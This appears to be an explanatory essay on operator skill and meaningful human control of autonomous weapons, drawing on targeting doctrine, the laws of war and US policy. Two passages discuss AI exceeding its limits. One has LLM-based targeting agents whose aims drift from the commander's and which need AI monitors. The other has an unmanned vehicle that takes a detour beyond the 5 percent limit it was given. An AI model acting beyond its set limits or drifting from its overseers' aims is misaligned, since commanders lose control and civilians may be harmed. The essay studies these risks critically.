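# Operator Skill and Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons

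## What a supervisor of an autonomous weapon does and may need to know

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy in this field, and much of the writing on the subject starts from it. A few such weapons are decades old. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Newer ones can attack a wider range of targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack a target without a radio link. But *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that nobody has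 yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest.

Most governments and campaigners agree that a human should keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what control means. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) complained that many people in the debate know little about how armies choose targets. Whoever exercises the control has to know how the weapon works, what the target is, and who lives near it. A narrower question is whether someone without combat training could do this, or would only approve whatever the machine proposes.

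Armies will have to decide in practice what these supervisors need to know. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters, with an initial operating capability due by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners set December 4, 2026 as the date for directing the armed services on career fields for robotics. If robotics becomes a separate career, a soldier could spend twenty years working with unmanned weapons without ever serving in an infantry company or a cockpit.

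### Weapons, software and the loop

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to people. An American example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a program of record in March 2026. Ukraine has Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. The US directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that only advises seems to fall outside it. Bondar and Mande argue that the directive should cover such software, because the drone only delivers the force, while the software behind it can select targets and will soon do so without a person's approval. Ekelhof made a milder argument in 2018, that software that determines which data an analyst sees, and how the data are labeled, can shape the target list as much as anything built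 into a weapon.

Writers on the subject describe the human's role by its place in a decision loop. In the loop, the human must approve each attack. On the loop, the human watches and can stop an attack. Off the loop (some say "out of the loop"), the human has no part once the weapon is active. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare these respectively to a car's collision warning, which leaves the braking to the driver, a surgical robot that operates under a surgeon's supervision, and a robot vacuum cleaner. The Pentagon's categories (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, autonomous) roughly match the three roles.

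Whether an operator is in or on the loop depends on how an army uses a weapon, and only partly on what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which means the operator is in the loop. A person may also have the right to stop a weapon but no time to do so. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), for example, humans may oversee the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles or rockets, but they cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machines.

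The operator is the person at the controls who starts, watches or stops the weapon. "Supervisor" is a broader term for anyone responsible for checking the weapon's targeting, including analysts and commanders who may never touch the controls.

### One target, from the commander's aim to the damage assessment

NATO and US forces handle planned targets in a six-phase cycle. Ekelhof reconstructed it from doctrine, courses, exercises and talks with more than fifty practitioners. Cherry and Johnson, both US military lawyers, applied the US version to an autonomous weapon. An invented case shows what the people in the cycle do. An enemy brigade is firing rockets at a port from truck-mounted launchers hidden in a town thirty kilometers away.

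Political leaders set the purpose of the campaign and the broad kinds of target they will allow. The force commander turns this into tasks, such as stopping the rocket fire, destroying the launchers and leaving the town's water supply intact. To do this, the commander has to understand the campaign, the political limits and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when and how troops may use force. Software plays a small part in setting the aim, although the company Scale AI has described AI agents that would present commanders with proposed courses of action.

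Analysts then look for the launchers, with a lot of help from software. Delta takes in drone video, satellite images, sound sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. In the invented case, a program compares satellite images night by night, flags some long vehicles going into a disused bus garage, and labels them as launchers. The analyst has to know what else looks like a launcher from above and how often the program confuses the two.

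The next step is to build the intelligence file, which takes most of the labor. Some practitioners put intelligence work at 85 to 90 percent of all targeting. Analysts and targeting officers work out what the garage does for the brigade, how it connects to the rest of the enemy's forces and what would follow from its loss. A study of a whole enemy system can take months. They vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the garage serves the brigade. They also validate it by checking it against the commander's aim, the law and the rules of engagement, and by asking what happens if they leave it alone. Software can gather and sort the material faster than any staff, but people have to know how old each piece is and how far to trust it, because files go out of date. Ekelhof mentions a hospital that fighters use as a command center and that local people move back into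 a week later. In the invented town, the brigade leaves after nine days and the water company starts using the garage to park its drilling trucks, which are long and have a mast folded along the roof.

Weapons specialists match a weapon to the target. They pick a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. They also estimate the harm to civilians, for which they need to know what the warhead does to a brick wall and who is in the neighboring apartments at what hour. Software was already helping with both calculations when Ekelhof wrote. The staff has to redo the forecast of civilian harm whenever conditions change. An autonomous weapon makes this forecast harder because it might strike anywhere in the area it searches, so the staff has to consider every street there.

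A legal adviser reviews the target and presents it to the commander with the other specialists. The adviser has to know the law and understand the intelligence well enough to notice when it is insufficient. The commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends it until better intelligence arrives. Cherry and Johnson hold that a commander may approve an autonomous weapon only if reasonably convinced, in good faith, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive relative to the military gain. Rules of engagement can also limit the weapon. Here the commander allows it to attack only launchers, in a two-square-kilometer area around the garage, between two and four in the morning. To set these limits well, the commander needs some idea of what the weapon will do within them. Software produces much of what the commander reads at this point, though it has no formal role in the approval.

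Bondar and Mande count three to six people in the crew for a typical drone strike in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. In the invented case, the munition reaches the garage, and its software matches a long vehicle with something folded along the roof. An operator in the loop gets the image and has to approve or reject the strike. An operator on the loop has perhaps twenty seconds to notice that something is wrong and abort. If everyone is off the loop, nobody looks at the image. Cherry and Johnson insist that the commander's duty to call off a bad attack lasts until the moment of the strike, but the commander can act on that duty only if somebody sees the new facts.

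Even a correct approval may not cover what happens later. The Just Security analysis describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions leave unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks individually, and an operator who had to decide would need to know what the commander had meant to approve.

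After an attack, analysts assess the damage, and their findings are used in the next round of planning. Phalanx and Iron Dome can check automatically whether they have destroyed what they shot at. It is harder to establish whether a wrecked vehicle was a launcher, and harm to civilians is not always visible from the air. People may have to inspect the site to find out, for example, that a suspected launcher in a garage was a drilling rig.

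Many attacks involve little of this targeting process. When a target appears unexpectedly, there is little time to compile a file on it, and defense against an incoming missile involves no elaborate targeting process. An air-defense crew works mostly with settings chosen beforehand.

### Four kinds of competence

The mistake at the garage had several causes, and the people who might have caught it would have needed different things.

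System knowledge means understanding how the weapon works, where it fails and what its displays mean. The engineer who trained the munition's recognition software has this knowledge. She knows, for example, that folded masts confuse the software, but she has never read a rule of engagement or an intelligence file.

Targeting knowledge covers the mission, the intelligence behind a target, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians. A civilian analyst who has followed the brigade for two years has plenty of it and would see at once that the file is nine days old. But he has never fired a weapon and does not know that this munition keeps searching after its radio link drops.

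A newly commissioned infantry lieutenant has had a year of combat training. She has practiced giving orders when exhausted, reporting clearly over a bad radio, and stopping an attack halfway through. Nobody has taught her to read the munition's display or a civilian-harm estimate, and she has never been in a battle.

Combat experience means having taken part in fighting. A shopkeeper who picked up a rifle to defend the port has it after three months, even if he never took a course. He may have seen that rocket crews leave within minutes of firing, and so recognize that men standing around a truck with cups of tea are probably not a rocket crew. He may also have learned a habit where he fought that is wrong for this town.

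A seasoned officer often has several of these at once, so they are easy to confuse. "Experienced operator" can mean someone with a thousand hours at a console or a year in the trenches. If an officer is better than a student at spotting the drilling truck, we can't tell from the result alone whether the officer's combat experience, courses or familiarity with the software made the difference.

### Four answers

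On one view, judgment formed in combat is indispensable because procedures don't cover every situation, and someone has to recognize when they don't. NATO's targeting doctrine, as quoted by Ekelhof, states that it "requires judgment in application", but the phrase doesn't specify where that judgment comes from. Some US senators worry about losing such skills. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft bill that would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills".

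Others hold that training in the system and in targeting is enough. The US directive fits this view best. It requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and in doctrine, tactics and procedures, and it does not mention combat experience.

Another view is that no operator can control a weapon at machine speed, so control must come earlier, in the design and in the limits people set before launch. Bondar and Mande think operators will be unable to keep up with the volume of data or the tempo of decisions. In April 2026 the chair of a UN expert group listed controls that mostly belong to this earlier stage, including effects that people can anticipate, mission parameters that the weapon cannot significantly change and a defined area of operation. The list also includes timely deactivation, which again involves the operator. Elliot Winter, a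 law lecturer who discusses the list in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, would go further and keep every such weapon under direct human control throughout.

These views can be compatible. An analyst who has three weeks to review a file does a different job from a crew that has twelve seconds to respond to a missile, so they probably need different preparation.

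The remaining answer is that no skill makes such weapons acceptable, because it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine. This objection does not depend on how operators perform, so better evidence about them could not refute it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations are calling for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. They have not yet succeeded. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that US and Russian opposition kept a UN arms conference in November 2026 from reaching a treaty mandate.

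## What meaningful human control means and what each definition asks of the human

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread after *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, notes that the phrase had been used about robotic warfare a decade earlier, but the 2013 paper made it a demand. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet its defense ministry had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude the loose sense in which every weapon is under human control because somebody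 sets some of its parameters.

Article 36 set three requirements. A person must start the attack by a positive action, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens, and both the operator and the planners must have adequate information. That information includes the target's surroundings, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that place. Most of this is targeting knowledge, but understanding why a machine has proposed a target also takes some knowledge of the system. Article 36 does not list combat training or combat experience as a requirement.

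The requirements apply to each attack separately. If a weapon makes several attacks that each require a fresh look at the target and its surroundings, control over the mission as a whole isn't enough. Many people later dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the shortened phrase could equally mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The difference affects who can exercise control. An engineer who knows nothing about a particular target can still control a weapon system, in the sense of deciding what it will be able to do, but controlling an individual attack requires knowledge of its target.

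### From the light bulb to full awareness

Article 36 (2015) held that control must at least be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. The person fires a weapon with each press but has no idea of the target or the consequences.

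Horowitz and Scharre compare a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows the target's location only from sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide, and a computer steers the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful and appropriate. The two cases might look similar to an observer, but they differ in what the person knows and whether that knowledge affects the decision. An inspector therefore can't establish meaningful control just by confirming that a human presses the button.

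The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on autonomous weapons, proposed a much higher standard in 2014. It would require the commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone cannot be recalled once it leaves a sling. If hardly any past weapon meets this standard, applying it shows little about what autonomy changes.

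Their own definition has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. And engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

"Enough" here means enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. That is a sensible measure, but it doesn't account for differences in what operators know. Two people can see the same image of the garage, and only one of them may know that a drilling truck also carries a folded mast. Training has to supply that knowledge. The training that Horowitz and Scharre describe is mostly about how the weapon will behave in given surroundings and where its limits are, and they don't explain how an operator learns to recognize a truck.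 They accept missiles that nobody can recall because a trained operator knows before launch what the missile will do.

### What the human is for

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human from the reasons people give for wanting one involved. The human is a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. The human also makes it possible to hold someone accountable if the attack breaks the law. Finally, the human is a moral agent, so that a person rather than a machine makes decisions about other people's lives.

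These roles call for different abilities. A person acting as a fail-safe has to notice that something is wrong, which is much easier if they know how the weapon usually fails. To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to establish intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard if the accused could not have understood what the machine was doing. But almost any adult who understands that people may die can be a moral agent, so someone with no training might fill that role well and still be useless as a fail-safe. People who disagree about whether a civilian could supervise a weapon may have different roles in mind.

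Amoroso and Tamburrini would have any treaty require training for users. Users would learn where autonomous targeting fails, for instance when the surroundings change in ways the designers did not model or when enemy machines interfere. They would also practice using advanced technology without giving up their own judgment. But training can't help much if users can't understand the machine, so the weapon would have to present its data in a form that people can take in and explain why it is recommending or about to take an action. Deep neural networks mostly could not do this when Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote, and the two concluded that weapons without these properties were incompatible with proper human control. They allowed that defenses against sudden attack may need separate rules, because no one can follow an explanation in a split second.

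In their view, how much authority the human should have depends on the weapon and where it is used. They use a five-step scale, which they adapted slightly from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normally |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Normally |
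| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | For targets that people chose in planning, or in places such as deserts and the high seas, if a person confirms that no civilians are there |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | For defending sites or vehicles with people in them, as Iron Dome does |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | Never |

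Levels 2 and 3 both put the human in the loop, but at level 2 the operator has to compare several targets, at least a little, while at level 3 the operator can just approve a single proposal. This difference disappears if the program ranks its suggestions and the operator always takes the first. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that loitering, swarming and machine learning all make a weapon less predictable and so call for the higher levels of control. The munition over the garage loiters, which is one reason not to let an operator merely approve its choices. If its software learned to recognize launchers from examples, that is another.

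But the scale measures authority, which is only part of control. An operator at level 2 has the authority to choose but can't choose well if they can't tell a launcher from a drilling truck.

### One person or several

Several people normally share the work of an attack, and Horowitz and Scharre think they can also share the knowledge it requires. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commander who approved it, and each of them is accountable for their own part. No operator needs the complete picture, although relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly.

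Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, are stricter on one point. The two philosophers borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Addiction can undermine the first condition, and brainwashing the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

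The first condition, tracking, is that the whole system of people and machines responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, and it requires more than being right. A system tracks whether children are at the target when it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. Its behavior would also have to change if the commander's reasons changed. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work very well, but it was relying on the background, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would therefore have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

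Tracking matters to a supervisor because a good record can hide the software's tendency to mistake drilling trucks for launchers. An operator may have approved fifty correct strikes on launchers without learning that the software reacts to anything long with a folded mast. Only someone who knows what the software responds to, or has seen it tested on drilling trucks, has reason to expect the error.

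The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or operate the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organization can fail this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine because they have too little training or experience in using it. No one person has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

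This disagreement is narrower than it seems, since the person who meets the tracing condition need not be the operator. But the condition does limit how the work can be divided. An army could not make up for a commander's ignorance by employing a brilliant engineer, unless the engineer also took responsibility for the attacks or taught the commander what she knew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are referring to experience with the system, which a person can get without having been in a battle.

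Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. A commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that can't operate within the law still has meaningful control over it on this account and is guilty of the result.

### Control before launch

Some people would place human control well before the moment of attack. Ekelhof's account of targeting suggests this, because many people make decisions before anyone launches a weapon. The Dutch government called the idea "the wider loop". Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control with no operator during the attack, provided that the commander has followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. The procedure would confine the weapon to circumstances in which it does what the commander intends. If the commander used it elsewhere, the commander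 would clearly be to blame. Others extend control to the weapon's whole life cycle, from research and testing to the training of its users.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this reasoning only for targets that planners know to exist and can locate with reasonable certainty. It is of little use when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity. They worry most about applying it to weapons that loiter among civilians, because the conditions that justified the launch may have changed by the time the weapon strikes, as happened at the garage.

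Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would give up the word "control" altogether. They think that control in the sense of constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the how to them. (Devitt had used the same phrase in 2023 for a slightly different scheme, in which commanders write instructions in advance, rather as patients write directives about their medical care.)

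An invented story illustrates the idea. A commander has a badly wounded soldier and can't get a helicopter, so he orders an unmanned ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves it once he hears of it.

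Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good conduct, much like what one would expect of a human subordinate. That is easy to accept for an ambulance, but many people worry that an autonomous weapon would do the same thing and exceed its limits because it had inferred what the commander really wanted. The story illustrates what command over a machine might be like, but it gives little reason to allow a weapon the same freedom.

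None of these proposals removes the need for skill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether it can obey the law in this particular place. The general must also consider whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether the staff could shut the weapon down at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators have trained. The general therefore needs to know a good deal about the system and to consider how well the operators know it. Hepworth and colleagues likewise say that commanders would need realistic practice with the machines to learn their limits.

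The skill also changes when it is needed at an earlier stage. An operator looking at the garage has to recognize that a truck is the wrong one, while a planner has to foresee, days before, that such a truck might turn up and set limits that keep the weapon away when it does. Planners have more time and can ask the engineer and the water company, but they have to think of the question first. That foresight may be harder to teach than recognition.

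### When software decides what the human sees

Mission command assumes that the subordinate understands the order. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) doubts that this holds for agents built on large language models, which can plan a task, use other tools and check their own progress. Armies want them to combine data from hundreds of sensors. A commander might tell an agent that there is probably a hostage in one of several trucks, and the agent would work out which cameras to consult and what to look for. The Pentagon seems keen on this approach, and in January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct unmanned vehicles in plain language.

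She objects that such an agent takes over the parts of the work that called for judgment. It decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human. It breaks the commander's aim into smaller aims and reorders them as things change, so the aim it pursues may drift from the commander's. It also remembers earlier cases and may treat two situations differently even if they look the same to the person watching.

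Davidovic proposes a modest minimum: human judgment must help explain why the weapon hit this target and not another. She argues that the usual safeguards don't meet it. Decisions made in development and testing are too remote from the result. People can't follow the AI agent in real time, so they would need another AI to watch it, and would then be judging that second AI's reports. Having a human make the final decision is not enough either. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police never told her about the video that proved his alibi. Although the prosecutor made the final decision, the police's omission explains the mistake.

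The comparison is good, though it also shows where the argument depends on the software. Prosecutors have always relied on the police, and commanders on their analysts. Horowitz and Scharre accept such reliance because the other person can answer for their part, which an agent can't do. Whether anybody else can answer for the agent's part depends on whether there is time to open some of the original footage and check what the agent left out. Davidovic also limits her claim to some agents in some tasks, and concedes that it is unclear how far armies have got with them. She thinks human control can still reduce the risk from simpler software, such as the object recognition in a one-way attack drone.

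If she is right, the people overseeing these agents will need very different training. They would have to judge whether a machine is performing as it should, and might know little about any particular target. That would take specialized knowledge of the system, which they wouldn't get from a year in the infantry or two years of following an enemy brigade.

### Whether the human is worth having

All these definitions assume that a well-informed human will judge reasonably well. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller calls this human an idealization. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended, and that no such soldier exists. His evidence includes a ​simulated combat exercise in which Army Rangers and Navy SEALs, with little sleep and in extreme weather, did worse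 on mental tests than people who are drunk or sedated. In another experiment, anxious police officers nearly doubled their rate of wrong decisions about whether to shoot, to almost 20 percent.

According to Heller, training does little to reduce bias. Telling people about their biases or asking them to take more care has little effect, and teaching statistical reasoning has worked mainly on simple tasks. Holding people accountable improves their judgment somewhat but does not remove the bias. People who supervise machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which affects experts as well as beginners. Warnings that the machine may be wrong don't eliminate this bias and can make people distrust the machine when it is right.

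In a 1993 study he cites, Perrin, Barnett and Walrath had naval officers assess the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and gave more weight to evidence that fit their conclusion. Experienced tactical officers had the same biases as the trainees.

This weakens the case for relying on seasoned judgment, but it doesn't show that seasoned officers are no better than beginners. Two people can share a bias while one of them still identifies more aircraft correctly. The beginners were also naval trainees, so the comparison doesn't cover people with no military training. Much of Heller's evidence on stress comes from exhausted or frightened people, so it applies more to a soldier under fire than to an analyst reviewing a file in an office, for whom automation bias is probably the greater danger.

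Heller expects that machines will in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that they might, but still object to autonomous weapons. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them. A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy can decide not to. An autonomous weapon would use force every time its rules allowed it, so a war in which every machine obeyed the law could still be crueler than one with human soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity. A footnote in Article 36's 2013 paper makes the related point that choosing to comply with a rule has value only if one is free to choose otherwise.

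Heller's evidence about bias doesn't refute this argument, which doesn't depend on humans making fewer mistakes. A commander could program some restraint in advance, for example by forbidding attacks on retreating troops, but that would protect only the people the commander had thought of. The rocket crew washing their shirts behind the garage are lawful targets, and they would be spared only if someone saw them and decided to leave them alone.

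A supervisor who is there for this reason needs to see who the people are, have time to think, and have a real right to refuse. Knowing how the munition works matters much less. Combat training might teach a supervisor to recognize when an attack is unnecessary, or it might make it harder to hold back once the order has come.

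## What law and military policy require of the person who decides

The laws of war set out what the person who decides on an attack must do, but they do not list the qualifications that person needs. Armies have to find or train people who can carry out these duties. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but its core rules on attacks also bind them as customary law.

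### Three rules, and who has to follow them

Distinction, the most basic rule, allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher contributes by its nature, while the bus garage in the invented town contributed only through its use, which ended when the brigade drove away. If attackers doubt whether a building that normally serves civilians still does, they must presume that it does.

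Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Both are judged by what was expected before the attack, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills far more people than anyone could reasonably have expected.

Article 57, the rule on precautions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and to refrain from launching a disproportionate attack.

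Governments argued over that phrase. Some feared that it would burden junior officers with judgments that only senior commanders could make, and Switzerland accepted the duties only for commanders of a battalion or larger unit until it dropped this reservation in 2005. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, wrote in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol that most governments wanted one rule for every rank, because junior officers in close combat also make grave decisions about civilians. The commentary concludes that an army's high command must instruct even low-ranking people well enough to act correctly. This comes close to a training requirement for attackers, but the commentary is not part of the treaty.

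In the garage example, the phrase clearly covers the commander and the targeting staff. An operator in the loop who can approve or reject the strike also decides, in the ordinary sense of the word. The operator on the loop is harder to classify. Britain's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict gives the planning duties to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. People without that discretion must still call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

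This last duty comes from another part of Article 57, under which an attack must stop if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. Whether this becomes apparent depends on who is looking. A water engineer would recognize the drilling truck at once, but an operator who has never seen one might watch it for the full twenty seconds without realizing that it is not a military target. Assigning a competent person to the screen is arguably itself a feasible precaution, at least when the army has one available.

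Under the Protocol, governments must teach the law to their forces, commanders must make sure that their subordinates know their obligations, and legal advisers must be available to commanders. No rule in the Protocol requires combat training. The law does distinguish people by status. A member of the armed forces may take part in fighting regardless of her combat experience. A civilian contractor who approves strikes does not violate the laws of war merely by doing so, but the enemy may attack him while he does it, and may prosecute him after capture for killings that a soldier could lawfully commit. An army therefore has good reason to use soldiers rather than civilians as supervisors, however it trains them.

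### The reasonable military commander

Someone still has to weigh military advantage against civilian lives, and courts need a standard for judging the result. The best-known standard comes from a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. In its June 2000 report, the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and harm to civilians. It suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander".

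This seems to favor experience. But the committee added that commanders with different doctrines, national histories and degrees of combat experience would not always agree in close cases either. It therefore assumed that some commanders have seen less combat than others, and it required no minimum amount of experience. It also expected reasonable commanders to agree about many attacks that caused clearly disproportionate harm. The report was only advice to a prosecutor, so it bound no court.

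The tribunal's own judges used different words in 2003, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected, and did not specify that this person be a combat commander. The Red Cross commentary likewise treats the comparison as a matter of common sense and good faith, although it was written with military commanders in mind.

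An older case shows how far good faith can go. In 1948 an American court at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the court judged him on the situation as it appeared to him then, even if he had been wrong. (It still sentenced him to twenty years on other charges.)

But honesty and accurate information are not quite enough to make the comparison. Someone also has to put a value on destroying four launchers, which takes targeting knowledge, in this case knowing what the launchers can do to a port. An infantry officer may have learned this under rocket fire, and the civilian analyst by following the brigade for two years. Neither the committee's standard nor the judges' gives more weight to one source than the other. The comparison also requires a forecast of civilian harm,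 and combat experience provides only some of the knowledge for that. Researchers have since tested the committee's guess by giving the same cases to officers and academic experts.

So the standard assumes some military understanding, but that understanding need not come from combat. It applies to the decision regardless of the person's record, so an inexperienced officer gets no allowance, much as English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. Under criminal law, however, an operator who did not know what the weapon was doing might escape punishment for an unlawful attack, though the state would still be responsible for it. An army that taught its operators little could therefore put civilians at greater risk while making the operators less likely to go to prison.

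### American and British policy

The US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, and the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still cited that version as current policy in April 2026. The surrounding policy has moved faster, with Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calling in January 2026 for the department to adopt artificial intelligence at "wartime speed".

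The directive requires designers to build weapons that let their users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. It need not include manual control, but people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

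The directive says that the people who authorize, direct or operate such a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. An officer who authorizes an attack has no separate checklist. Deveraux (2026) complains in *A Human-Centric Framework* that this general duty could apply to any weapon, and that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in a short document.

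The armed services must establish training, tactics and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Trained operators must be able to understand the displays. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or request human input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though there are exemptions, including for supervised defenses of bases and ships. These officials approve a type of weapon, so nobody at that level would look at the file on the garage.

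In a monograph published by the US Army War College in January 2026, Deveraux argues that the Pentagon should define human judgment by what happens before launch. If a staff trained and certified on autonomous weapons has planned a lawful attack, that would count as the appropriate judgment. He borrows the principle from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who thought direct control over every part of an attack would overburden people in combat. The commander would still have to authorize the launch. That authority might rest with a division or a joint task force for weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and with a brigade or even a battalion for less controversial ones.

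Under his proposal, soldiers would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers do. He rejects the idea that commanders and operators could rely on experience gained on the job and treat an autonomous weapon as one more kind of artillery. He also proposes a planning checklist that covers flight paths, attack areas and how long a weapon may go without human contact. When an attack goes wrong, he would require an investigation and have the lessons sent to the people who design the weapons and train the users, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

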